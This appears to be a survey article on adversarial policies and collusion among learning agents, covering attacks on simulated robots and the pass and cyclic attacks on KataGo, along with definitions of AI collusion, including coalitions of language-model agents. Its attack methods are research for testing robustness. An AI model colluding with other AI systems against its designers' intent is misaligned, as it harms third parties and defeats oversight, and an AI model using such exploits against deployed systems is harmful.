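# Adversarial Policies and Collusion in Repeated Games Between Learning Agents

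## Games, adversarial policies and collusion: the basic ideas

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one particular agent fail, using only moves the game allows. Early demonstrations used simulated robot games. The best-known example is in the board game Go, where Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, defeated a program that plays far above human level. The topic is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment, and it takes most of its vocabulary from game theory. It also relates to collusion, an older subject in economics, because an agent with several opponents may face some that work together, and opponents that meet it repeatedly have time to learn to cooperate.

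### Policies, rewards and Markov games

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. In current systems the rule is usually a trained neural network, which often outputs probabilities over actions rather than a single choice. A *reward* is a number the agent receives as it acts, and training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward over time.

The standard model for several agents in one environment is the *Markov game*. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) uses the two-player form, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function and a reward function for each player. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, based on the current state and both players' actions. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how play reached the current state. Each player tries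 to maximize its discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Go is zero-sum, and its reward arrives only when the game ends.

Suppose that one of the two players, the *victim*, does not learn during the attack. Such a victim is called *frozen*, and to the attacker it is part of how the environment responds. Gleave and colleagues formalize this by putting the victim's policy inside the transition function, which turns the two-player game into an ordinary one-player problem. Any general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm can then serve as the attack. The assumption of a frozen victim is fairly realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining does not introduce new faults.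 *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that attackers can likewise treat a whole victim team as part of the environment if every member keeps to a fixed policy.

Most strong game-playing programs learn by *self-play*, playing against current or past copies of themselves. An attacker instead uses *victim-play*, in which the adversary plays many games against a frozen victim and trains only on its own moves, because training on the victim's moves would teach it to imitate the victim rather than exploit it. Studies differ in how much access they give the attacker. Gleave and colleagues let it observe only the victim's actions (black-box access). Wang and colleagues also let it run the victim's network on any position, but not read the network's weights (gray-box access).

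### Best response, exploitability and equilibrium

The *best response* to a fixed policy is the policy that earns the most against it. When the victim's policy is frozen, the attacker looks for a best response to it, or for a policy close enough to one to win.

How badly can a best response hurt? The usual measure starts from the *value* of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall of player $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ as

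$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)),$$

where $v_i^*$ is the value of the game for player $i$, $b(\pi_i)$ is the opponent's best response, and $v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$ is what player $i$ earns on average against it. The *exploitability* of a pair of policies is the average of the two players' shortfalls. When only one policy is under study, its own shortfall is the figure of interest, and the term *exploitability* covers that as well.

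Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the formula. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, and so averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors averages 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. No mixture of the three can do better than the best of them, so constant paper is the best response. The value of the game is zero because the rules treat both players alike. Against constant paper, the rock-heavy player averages −0.25 where perfect play would average 0, so its exploitability is 0.25.

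A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rock-paper-scissors has only one, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. Every opponent of such a player wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third on average, so the player's exploitability is zero.

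The same protection holds in every two-player zero-sum game. At an equilibrium, the opponent cannot raise its own average by switching to another policy. Because the game is zero-sum, the opponent can lower the first player's average only by raising its own, so no switch can bring the first player below the value of the game. If the game favours one seat, the guarantee covers only what the player's seat is worth, but no opponent comes out ahead on average over an equal number of games in each seat. This protection does not guarantee a profit. The one-third player breaks even on average against the rock-heavy player, while constant paper, a terrible policy in general, wins an average of a quarter of a point per round.

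Nobody can compute a best response or exploitability exactly in a large game, because a true best response requires a pass through the whole tree of possible play. Timbers and colleagues estimate that Go has roughly 10<sup>170</sup> decision points. Researchers instead train an attacker and measure how well it does. The best response earns at least as much as any trained attacker, so the attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. A successful attack therefore proves that the victim has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the victim is sound, because the attacker may have trained too briefly or got stuck.

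Exploitability can also hide large differences in skill. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particular line with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to a best response, so they have the same exploitability, even though the first is much better at chess. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit. This matters for security because a weakness that takes more training to find than the victim took to build is a different problem from one that a hobbyist can find in a week.

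Even a well-trained agent can be far from equilibrium. Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium. Practical training, however, stops after a finite time and may cycle instead. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always learns to beat its latest copy will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never settle. The usual response is *population training*, which trains an agent against a varied set of opponents. One form is league training, which keeps a roster of rivals. Another is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method of Lanctot and colleagues, which repeatedly trains a new policy against a mixture of the earlier ones and adds it to the set. The agent can still be vulnerable to strategies missing from its training population. If it has met only rock players and paper players, it will learn to always play paper, and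 the first scissors player will beat it every round.

### What changes with a third player

The safety argument above relies on one player's loss being the other's gain. It fails with three players, even if the payoffs still sum to zero, because a change in one opponent's strategy can hurt the first player and benefit the other opponent.

A second difficulty is that players who each choose an equilibrium strategy may not form an equilibrium together. Facebook AI illustrated this with the Lemonade Stand game when it presented its six-player poker program Pluribus. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any equally spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and rotating the ring gives infinitely many of them. If every player works out a different equilibrium and plays its part in it, they will almost certainly not end up equally spaced, and some will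 lose even though each played an exact equilibrium strategy. Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem, because any equilibrium policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other.

The definition of a Nash equilibrium considers only one player changing policy alone, not two changing together. In some three-player coin games, two players who settle their choices beforehand can take money from a third who plays a perfect equilibrium. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes a stricter notion, the *strong Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of policies from which no group of players, of any size, can change together so that every member strictly gains. A milder variant, due to Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz, counts a joint change as a threat only when the group's new policies are themselves stable, so that no member would do better still by breaking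 the agreement. Even the strict notion rules out only deals in which every member profits. An attacker who owns two agents does not need both to profit, and can let one lose heavily as long as the pair gains overall.

### What makes a policy adversarial

Two neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with an adversarial policy.

One way to attack a trained agent is to tamper with what it observes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) altered the inputs of agents trained on four Atari games with three learning algorithms, using full knowledge of their networks. All the agents were vulnerable, although two of the algorithms produced somewhat more resistant ones. Many real opponents cannot alter a victim's inputs directly. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian, who can change what a car's camera records by stepping into the road but cannot add noise to chosen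 pixels or make a building vanish. Like the pedestrian, an adversarial policy can change the victim's observations only by acting in the world they share.

An adversarial policy also differs from a player who is simply better. If someone trains a new Go program that beats the old one and everybody else too, Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call it an attack rather than progress in Go, even if the training took very little compute. They look instead for *non-transitivity*, a cycle of strength in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rock-heavy player from the worked example is part of such a cycle. It loses to constant paper by 0.25 a round and beats constant scissors by 0.25 a round, and constant scissors beats constant paper every time. In Go, the adversary beats the superhuman program, the program beats human amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary.

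Gleave and colleagues found the clearest laboratory case in a simulated game called You Shall Not Pass, where one humanoid robot has to run past another. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%, although it never stood up and spent the game on the ground in contorted positions. The researchers then masked the runner by replacing its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. As expected, the ordinary blocker did better against the masked runner, winning 78% of the time. But against the adversary, the masked runner won 99% of the time. Which runner is stronger therefore depends on the opponent, so the policies can't be ranked in a single order of strength. The experiment also shows that the adversary won mainly through its body position, an input that made the runner's network produce bad actions, rather than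 by physically blocking the runner.

### What counts as collusion

From here on, *collusion* means coordination by two or more agents for a joint gain at the expense of another party, against the rules or the designer's intent. The colluding agents form a *coalition*.

The clause about rules and intent separates collusion from ordinary teamwork. Bridge partners coordinate against the other pair because the game requires it. Two players at a six-seat poker table who secretly tell each other their cards are coordinating in much the same way, but they are cheating because the rules of poker forbid it. Many benchmark tasks in multi-agent learning resemble bridge. For example, Ma and colleagues study contests between a team of adversaries and a team of victims, in which the members of each team are meant to cooperate.

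Collusion differs from attacks that merely coincide because the attackers coordinate. Suppose two poker players have each studied the same opponent's habits and bet accordingly, but neither's choices depend on the other's. The opponent may lose as much to them as to a pair of cheats, so the losses alone don't show whether the two colluded. A rough test is to replace one of them with an ordinary player. If the other's winnings stay about the same, the attack was uncoordinated; if they collapse, the two were probably working together.

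Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, similarly define AI collusion broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They contrast it with two failures to cooperate: *miscoordination*, where the agents share a goal, and *conflict*, where their goals differ. They also explain that definitions from law and economics fit AI badly because they usually involve secrecy and a wish to collude, and it is hard to attribute a wish to a simple trading algorithm. This is a good reason to tie the definition to the designer's intent, which one can ask about, rather than the agent's. Lawyers further distinguish *explicit* collusion, in which the parties communicate, from *tacit* collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI agents, whose communication may look nothing like ours and whose choices may match because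 the agents share an origin.

Measuring collusion requires a baseline, and papers differ on which one to use. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents that share a task with an official objective $F_n$. It calls a coalition $\Delta$-collusive if its choices leave $F_n$ at least $\Delta$ below what the team would have achieved without collusion. Two agents could also meet this condition through honest mistakes, so the paper combines it with other evidence, including a separate model that reads the agents' conversations and a measure of how much the coalition gained. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) instead uses the Nash equilibrium as its baseline. Agents collude if they keep their own payoffs above the Nash level while a third party, such as the customers of two competing shops, falls below it. The first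 baseline suits agents that are supposed to cooperate, while the second suits agents that are supposed to compete, which is the usual situation for an agent under attack.

The equilibrium-based definition also includes punishment, which requires repeated play. In an *iterated game*, the same players play many times, so later moves can depend on earlier ones. Two sellers can then keep prices high without communicating if each responds to any undercutting with a period of low prices. In a single round, neither seller can retaliate afterward, so this kind of agreement can't be sustained.

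### Does the Go attack transfer to multi-agent training?

People often ask whether the attack on Go programs would work on agents that learned among many other agents. This combines three separate questions, and answering yes to one doesn't answer the other two.

*Does the method beat other agents that were trained among many agents?* This requires only that the same procedure work: freeze a victim, train an opponent against it, and see whether the victim fails. The victims might be drones or simulated predators, and their weakness need not resemble the one in Go. Ma and colleagues address this question most directly, with attacks on teams by adversaries that see only part of the environment.

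Training a Go program against a population of opponents might remove a known weakness, in which the program misjudges large ring-shaped groups of stones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness after they changed the type of neural network, and they name self-play as a likely remaining cause. In self-play, a program's only opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way, so the program may never explore the positions it misjudges. If they are right, more varied opponents should help. However, they inferred this cause by ruling out others, and only training a program against such a population would test whether it helps.

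*Does the method work with more than two players, some of them colluding?* Most research on adversarial policies has used two players. The team contests of Ma and colleagues have more agents but still only two sides, and the members of each side cooperate openly. These contests don't cover a victim who faces several apparent rivals, some of whom are secretly colluding.

### Three views

On one view, any agent produced by practical training can be beaten by an opponent trained against it. Such training does not reach equilibrium in a large game, and a policy short of equilibrium has a best response that exploits it. If the victim's policy is frozen, the attacker can also make as many attempts as its resources allow.

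Supporters of population training reply that the known failures come from narrow training, and that enough variety removes the weakness or makes it too hard to find. Lanctot and colleagues laid much of the groundwork for this view by showing that agents that learn together can overfit to one another's policies. Both sides can cite a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Policies from league training and PSRO were mostly harder to exploit than a policy pretrained as a single player, but a new attacker, trained until it stopped improving, eventually won more than half its games against every one of them. Whether that counts as protection depends on how much training the attack needs, which is what the two sides disagree about.

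The third view is that both camps focus on the wrong opponent. In games with more than two agents, an agent that no single opponent could exploit may still lose to two that cooperate, and training against varied opponents who each play for themselves would not prepare it for that. People who stress coalitions therefore disagree with supporters of population training about what the population should contain. They also disagree with the first camp about whether training a lone attacker against a victim measures the danger at all.

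## The view that a trained agent can be beaten by an opponent trained against it

Wang and colleagues assumed that the Go program they attacked had weaknesses, as any agent does if it doesn't play an equilibrium strategy. They didn't know whether anyone could find one with a reasonable amount of compute, because self-play tends to expose and remove the easy exploits. The case for expecting the attack to work widely therefore depends on how much compute it takes, and on whether that amount becomes impractical as victims get stronger.

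### Simulated robots

Early evidence came from games between simulated robots. Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against agents from a public collection that Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018. Each of these victims controls a jointed body and observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, plus the position of its opponent's joints. Bansal's team had trained the victims by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. The adversaries trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours per victim on four processor cores. They learned with a standard algorithm and received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, with nothing added to encourage odd behaviour.

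The adversaries still learned odd behaviour. The clearest success was the blocker in You Shall Not Pass, which won 86% of its episodes without ever standing up. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, the adversary played in goal and also stayed on the ground, yet it beat the median kicker more often than the best ordinary goalkeeper did. In Sumo Humans, a wrestler who falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, it won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did.

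To check whether any strange opponent would have done as well, Gleave and colleagues ran the victims against one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the adversary's results in those games. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50% of the time, which suggests that some of the adversary's success there did not require a clever opponent.

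The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the patterns that ordinary opponents produced. Under this model, the adversaries produced the least likely patterns, with the random opponent close behind. This fits the masking test, in which the runner nearly always won once it could no longer see the adversarial blocker. The adversary puts its body into positions that the victim's training hardly covered. But the random opponent was almost as far from the training data and still lost nearly every time in most of the games, so an attacker seems to need training to find the unfamiliar positions that make the victim lose.

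If the attack works through what the victim observes, an attacker who controls more of those observations should do better. Gleave and colleagues tested this by changing the wrestlers' bodies. A humanoid adversary's joint positions add 24 numbers to what the victim observes, while those of a four-legged "ant" add 15. The attack did much worse between ants. This compares only two bodies, and an ant may also be harder to topple than a humanoid for reasons unrelated to observations. Still, together with the masking test, the result suggests that seeing more of an opponent helps an agent in ordinary play but also gives an attacker more ways to influence it.

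An obvious remedy is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack, and the new adversary won at least as often as the first had. The first blocker had made the runner fall without touching it, while the second lay in the runner's path and tripped it. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging, since it suggests that retraining had stopped attacks that work purely by confusing the victim, and they proposed much more retraining with a growing pool of opponents. The success of the repeated attack matters more to the view that such attacks work widely, because developers who freeze a retrained agent give attackers a new fixed target.

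These victims were the best available in their games, but they were clumsy. The obvious reply was that better agents would have fewer holes.

### How the attack on KataGo works

Wang and colleagues targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which should have been hard to exploit. Its training had taken the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU. KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. A *policy head* gives a probability for each possible next move, and a *value head* estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, KataGo uses both in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which follows promising sequences of moves, adds one new position to its tree at a time, and favours the move it has explored most. The number of positions explored per move is the number of *visits*. The researchers estimate that KataGo's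 network plays at the level of a weak professional without search and is superhuman with more than 128 visits.

The adversary uses the same kind of training, modified to teach it to beat one player rather than to play Go well.

The adversary starts as a random network because the attacker has no access to KataGo's weights and so cannot copy them. A random start also encourages the adversary to explore for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better version of its victim. The network is small, and evaluating a position with it takes about a fiftieth of the computation that the strongest victim needs.

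A random network loses almost every game to a strong program, so it rarely gets the reward it needs to learn. The researchers therefore trained the adversary on a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers had published networks from its whole training history. The adversary first played an early version and moved to a later one whenever it won more than half its games, until it reached the strongest. The researchers then raised the victim's search from one visit per move to two, four, eight and so on. The adversary could also learn something from losses, because KataGo's training method teaches a network to predict other things too, such as which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game.

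The largest change is in the adversary's own search. A program in self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense because the opponent is a copy of itself. In victim-play the same prediction would be wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore developed *adversarial Monte Carlo tree search*, which treats the two players' turns differently. When it is the adversary's turn at a position $x$ in the search tree, the search follows the move leading to the position $c$ with the highest value of

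$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha \, \hat{\pi}(c \mid x) \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions explored so far from $c$ onward, $\hat{\pi}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the adversary's network gives to the move, and $S$ is the size of the tree beyond a position, counting only the adversary's turns and finished games. The first term favours moves with high estimated values, and the second favours moves that the network gives high probability but the search has rarely tried. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. On the victim's turns, the search draws a move from KataGo's policy head, which is why the attacker needs gray-box access. The search can therefore find a plan that any competent player would refute, as long as KataGo probably won't.

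This version of the search treats KataGo as if it played straight from its policy head. A more faithful recursive version reruns KataGo's search every time the tree reaches one of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits in each KataGo search. The researchers trained with the first version and used the recursive one for comparison.

### The pass attack

The first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones are "dead", meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. Computer programs mostly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which have no such discussion. In the slightly modified version used here, an algorithm removes only stones inside areas it can prove safe for the other side, and everything else counts as it stands.

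The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. KataGo passed, the adversary passed, and the game ended. KataGo got no points for areas that contained stray enemy stones, so the corner was enough for the adversary to win. Against KataGo's strongest network without search, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training it took 20.4 GPU days, 0.13% of what KataGo's training took. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and its lead at 134.5 points on average. One move later, it lost by an average of 86 points.

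Some observers replied that KataGo had lost on a technicality, because it would have won under human scoring. KataGo was set to play by the rules used to score the games, however. Wang and colleagues answered that it had trained on those rules among others, that its network receives the rules as an input, and that they had turned off every option designed to make it pass the way a human would.

A better reason to discount the attack is that it was narrow. Its win rate fell to 15% against KataGo with eight visits per move, or to 88% if the adversary used the recursive search. At 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% of its games even with the recursive search. The weakness was also shallow enough that a crude hand-written program, which put stones at random near the edge of the board, won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. The researchers then blocked the attack with a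 patch that forbids KataGo to pass until its only legal moves lie inside its own safe territory, and the pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. Up to this point, the work had shown only a bug and its fix.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the patched version of KataGo, with a curriculum that went up to 131,072 visits. The new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's ordinary play, in how it judges whether a group of stones is safe. In Go, players capture a group by filling its *liberties*, the empty points next to it.

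In a typical game the adversary plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. At about move 20 the adversary builds a small square group, which looks dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. Over more than a hundred moves the adversary encircles the ring from outside. In the game that the researchers analysed most closely, KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move at any time before move 189, and they think that someone with a few months' experience might have found one. After that move KataGo could no longer save the ring, and it lost the game. Typically KataGo's value head gives it more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and this estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

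The reason KataGo misjudges rings is still uncertain. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information around the ring and cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues compared positions in which changing one stone completed or broke a ring but barely affected the game, and found large differences in a few channels in one of the network's later layers. This is consistent with a specific misreading of rings but does not show that Wu's explanation is right.

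The win rates depend heavily on which version of KataGo was playing and how much it searched:

| Adversary | KataGo version | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Unpatched | None | 99.9% of 1,048 games |
| Pass | Patched | None | 0% of 1,000 games |
| Cyclic | Patched | None | 100% of 1,048 games |
| Cyclic | Unpatched | None | 100% of 1,000 games |
| Cyclic | Patched | 4,096 visits | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
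| Cyclic | Unpatched | 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Cyclic | Unpatched | 1 million visits | 82% of 50 games |
| Cyclic | Unpatched | 10 million visits | 72% of 50 games |

The often-quoted figure of "over 97%" refers to the unpatched program at 4,096 visits. The two figures at the highest search levels come from only 50 games each, so the 72% could easily be a dozen points too high or too low. Even so, ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the adversary used 600. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project website of FAR AI, where several of the authors worked, has individual game records which show that the adversary either captures the ring or has given away most of the board for nothing. In ten sample games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, the adversary won eight, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost two, by 155.5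 and 231.5.

Search protects KataGo to some extent. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary at 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But as the adversary kept training against victims that searched more, its traps became longer. In games against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions that it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in each.

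The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU days to train, about a hundred times as much compute as the pass adversary and 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Much of this went into running KataGo's own search during training games. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Supporters of the view can point out that a small fraction of the victim's training compute was enough to beat a program far above human level. Opponents can reply that one simple patch increased the compute needed a hundredfold, and that KataGo's later defences increased it again, though they did not end the attack.

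### Amateurs, experts and other programs

FAR AI's *Human games* shows that great skill at Go does not explain how a program can beat KataGo with a seventh of its training. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other, and the pass adversary by more than 250 points both times. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. It may have played worse against humans because its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have made much difference, since their adversaries had trouble even with some other versions of KataGo.

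Without further training, the adversary had limited success against other Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), both at settings that the researchers expected to be superhuman. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its opponents kept making moves it had not planned for. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

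People did much better with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to FAR AI, he won 14 of 15 games against a modified KataGo that was the strongest program open to challengers on the server at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring but was too far behind elsewhere. He also won after giving that program nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a top human beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues report that other players have since used the attack successfully against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

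Human success helps explain the low transfer figures. The weakness is common among strong Go programs, but the adversary's moves are fitted to KataGo. A person who understands the plan can adapt it to a different opponent, which the adversary could not do. This is a security risk because an attacker could discover a strategy on a program that anyone can download and then use it by hand against one that nobody can inspect. However, the evidence for this kind of transfer is confined to Go, and KataGo and ELF OpenGo both learned by the AlphaZero method of self-play with tree search, so it is weaker evidence about agents trained in other ways.

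### A second team's results

Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed a very similar attack to measure how exploitable an agent is. Their *approximate best response* method freezes the agent and trains an opponent against it with AlphaZero-style learning. During the search, the frozen agent's moves are sampled from its own policy. They first tested the method on Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, two games small enough for a computer to work out the exact best response. Attackers with neural networks recovered between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability, so a trained attacker comes close to the worst case, at least in games this small.

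They then applied it to Go programs they had trained as replicas of AlphaZero. A later version of their paper, as Wang and colleagues summarize it, reports win rates of 90% against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits. The replica's strength is hard to estimate because it never played humans or KataGo. Estimates by different methods for the program with 800 visits range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human.

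A second team's success makes it unlikely that the first result was peculiar to KataGo's code. It is weaker evidence that programs have many different vulnerabilities, because the exploit in the first version of Timbers and colleagues' paper closely resembles the pass attack, which a small patch stopped. The attacker filled up the board until the replica passed in a position it rated as a certain win, and the scoring rules then gave the game to the attacker.

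Timbers and colleagues had less success in chess. Their attacker learned to beat an agent that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not the same agent after 100,000 steps or more. They attribute this to a lack of signal, since an attacker that never wins has nothing to learn from. Even with search, the agent that withstood the attack could beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, at difficulty level 5 but no higher. The result shows that a method that works in Go can fail against a moderately good agent in another game. The chess agent may still have been exploitable, since a curriculum like the one used against KataGo might have got the attack started.

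### Does strong play make such attacks rare?

A more general objection comes from Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, who argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. Cycles of strength may therefore trouble self-play early in training, but they should matter less among very good players. Wang and colleagues take this to imply that matches involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. They respond that KataGo, which beats professionals, loses to a program that most amateurs can beat.

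That is a counterexample to the broad version of the claim, but not to a narrower version about how strong players do against one another, because the adversary is not a strong player. Wang and colleagues also rely on something like the narrower version. Nobody had tested KataGo at 4,096 visits against top professionals, so they estimated its strength by chaining results between programs and humans. They note that this estimate assumes that Elo ratings, which rank players by their results, are transitive at high levels of play.

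But the narrower version doesn't protect a victim. Exploitability depends on the best response among all possible policies, and an attacker can use one that plays badly against everyone else. Self-play seldom produces such an opponent. Timbers and colleagues guess that their replica had seen boards like the ones in their exploit only at the very start of training, and had later forgotten that those positions lose. Gleave and colleagues add that self-play can settle into a *local* equilibrium, where neither side can improve by making a small change to its policy. An attacker trained from a random network isn't limited to small changes.

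Transitivity among ordinary players may also explain how such weaknesses stay hidden. Professionals and hobbyists had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did. Opponents trying to play well had little reason to build a dead group and give away most of the board.

### From Go to other agents

Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to be harder to exploit than most systems, because it is far above human level and because playing Go trains an agent to deal with hostile opponents. By that reasoning, a successful attack on KataGo suggests that other agents are vulnerable too. But they acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Results from other games are mixed, since the attack did poorly in games between simulated ants, against two of the three humanoid wrestlers, and against the better-trained chess agent.

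All these victims were frozen, which is the condition that deployed systems are most likely to share. Replacing a deployed model from time to time helps somewhat, because an attack may not work on the new version. The cyclic adversary that beat the latest patched network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but it did poorly against a much earlier one. An adversary trained against that early network did not do well against the later ones. Replacement is not a reliable defense, though, since human players used the ring strategy to beat programs that separate teams had trained. None of these experiments included an agent that keeps learning while it plays, which is a different case.

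The attackers could also practise as much as they liked. The pass adversary played about 92,000 training games and the cyclic adversary about a million, and both could query KataGo's network on any position. This was easy because KataGo is free to download. Nobody can play a million rounds against a bank's trading system without being noticed or losing a great deal of money. Gleave and colleagues needed less access, but their adversaries still trained for 20 million timesteps. An attacker without a copy of the victim would have to practise on a similar system and hope that the attack also works on the real one. In Go, the attack transferred to other systems much better when humans played it than when the adversary did.

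The condition that multi-agent systems most often fail to meet is that the victim faces a single opponent. In KataGo's games, the adversary placed every opposing stone. Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker in a financial market can place orders that appear in the victim's data but cannot change anyone else's orders. The attacker then controls only part of what the victim observes, which should weaken the attack if the comparison between humanoids and ants carries over to markets. Other traders' behaviour also makes it harder to learn which of the attacker's moves harmed the victim, and those traders may gain some of what the victim loses.

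However, the guarantee that protects an equilibrium player in a two-player zero-sum game does not extend to other games in general. Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to zero-sum games for a related reason: even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity such as driving. For example, a car should brake when someone steps into the road, but a pedestrian who knows this can hold it up indefinitely.

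## The view that training against varied opponents removes the weakness

Supporters of population training accept that KataGo loses to an opponent most amateurs can beat, but they blame self-play and think better training could fix the problem. In self-play, a program that fails to punish one of its own mistakes never loses because of it, so it doesn't learn to stop making it. A varied enough set of opponents should include some that do punish the mistake.

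### Is self-play to blame for the ring weakness?

KataGo's developer gives an explanation along these lines in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong forum post about the Go research. Fights between large groups of stones vary enormously, and self-play explores the ordinary ones fairly well. Groups that form a ring are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. Rings also differ in size, in whether the group inside is alive or dead, in how many liberties each group has, and in whether the ring has an eye (an enclosed empty space that helps a group survive). The developer expects the network to have many separate flaws in this area. Each adversary probably finds one or two, more or less by chance, and then stops searching.

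A competing explanation is that the weakness comes from the type of network. KataGo and the other open programs that lose to the ring attack use *convolutional* networks, which read the board by combining small neighbourhoods, and this makes a ring hard to recognize. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program built around a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Training took 563 GPU days. According to FAR AI's page *Vision transformer*, the program plays about as well as the strongest professionals at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits. After further training against the program, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the program by hand at that setting.

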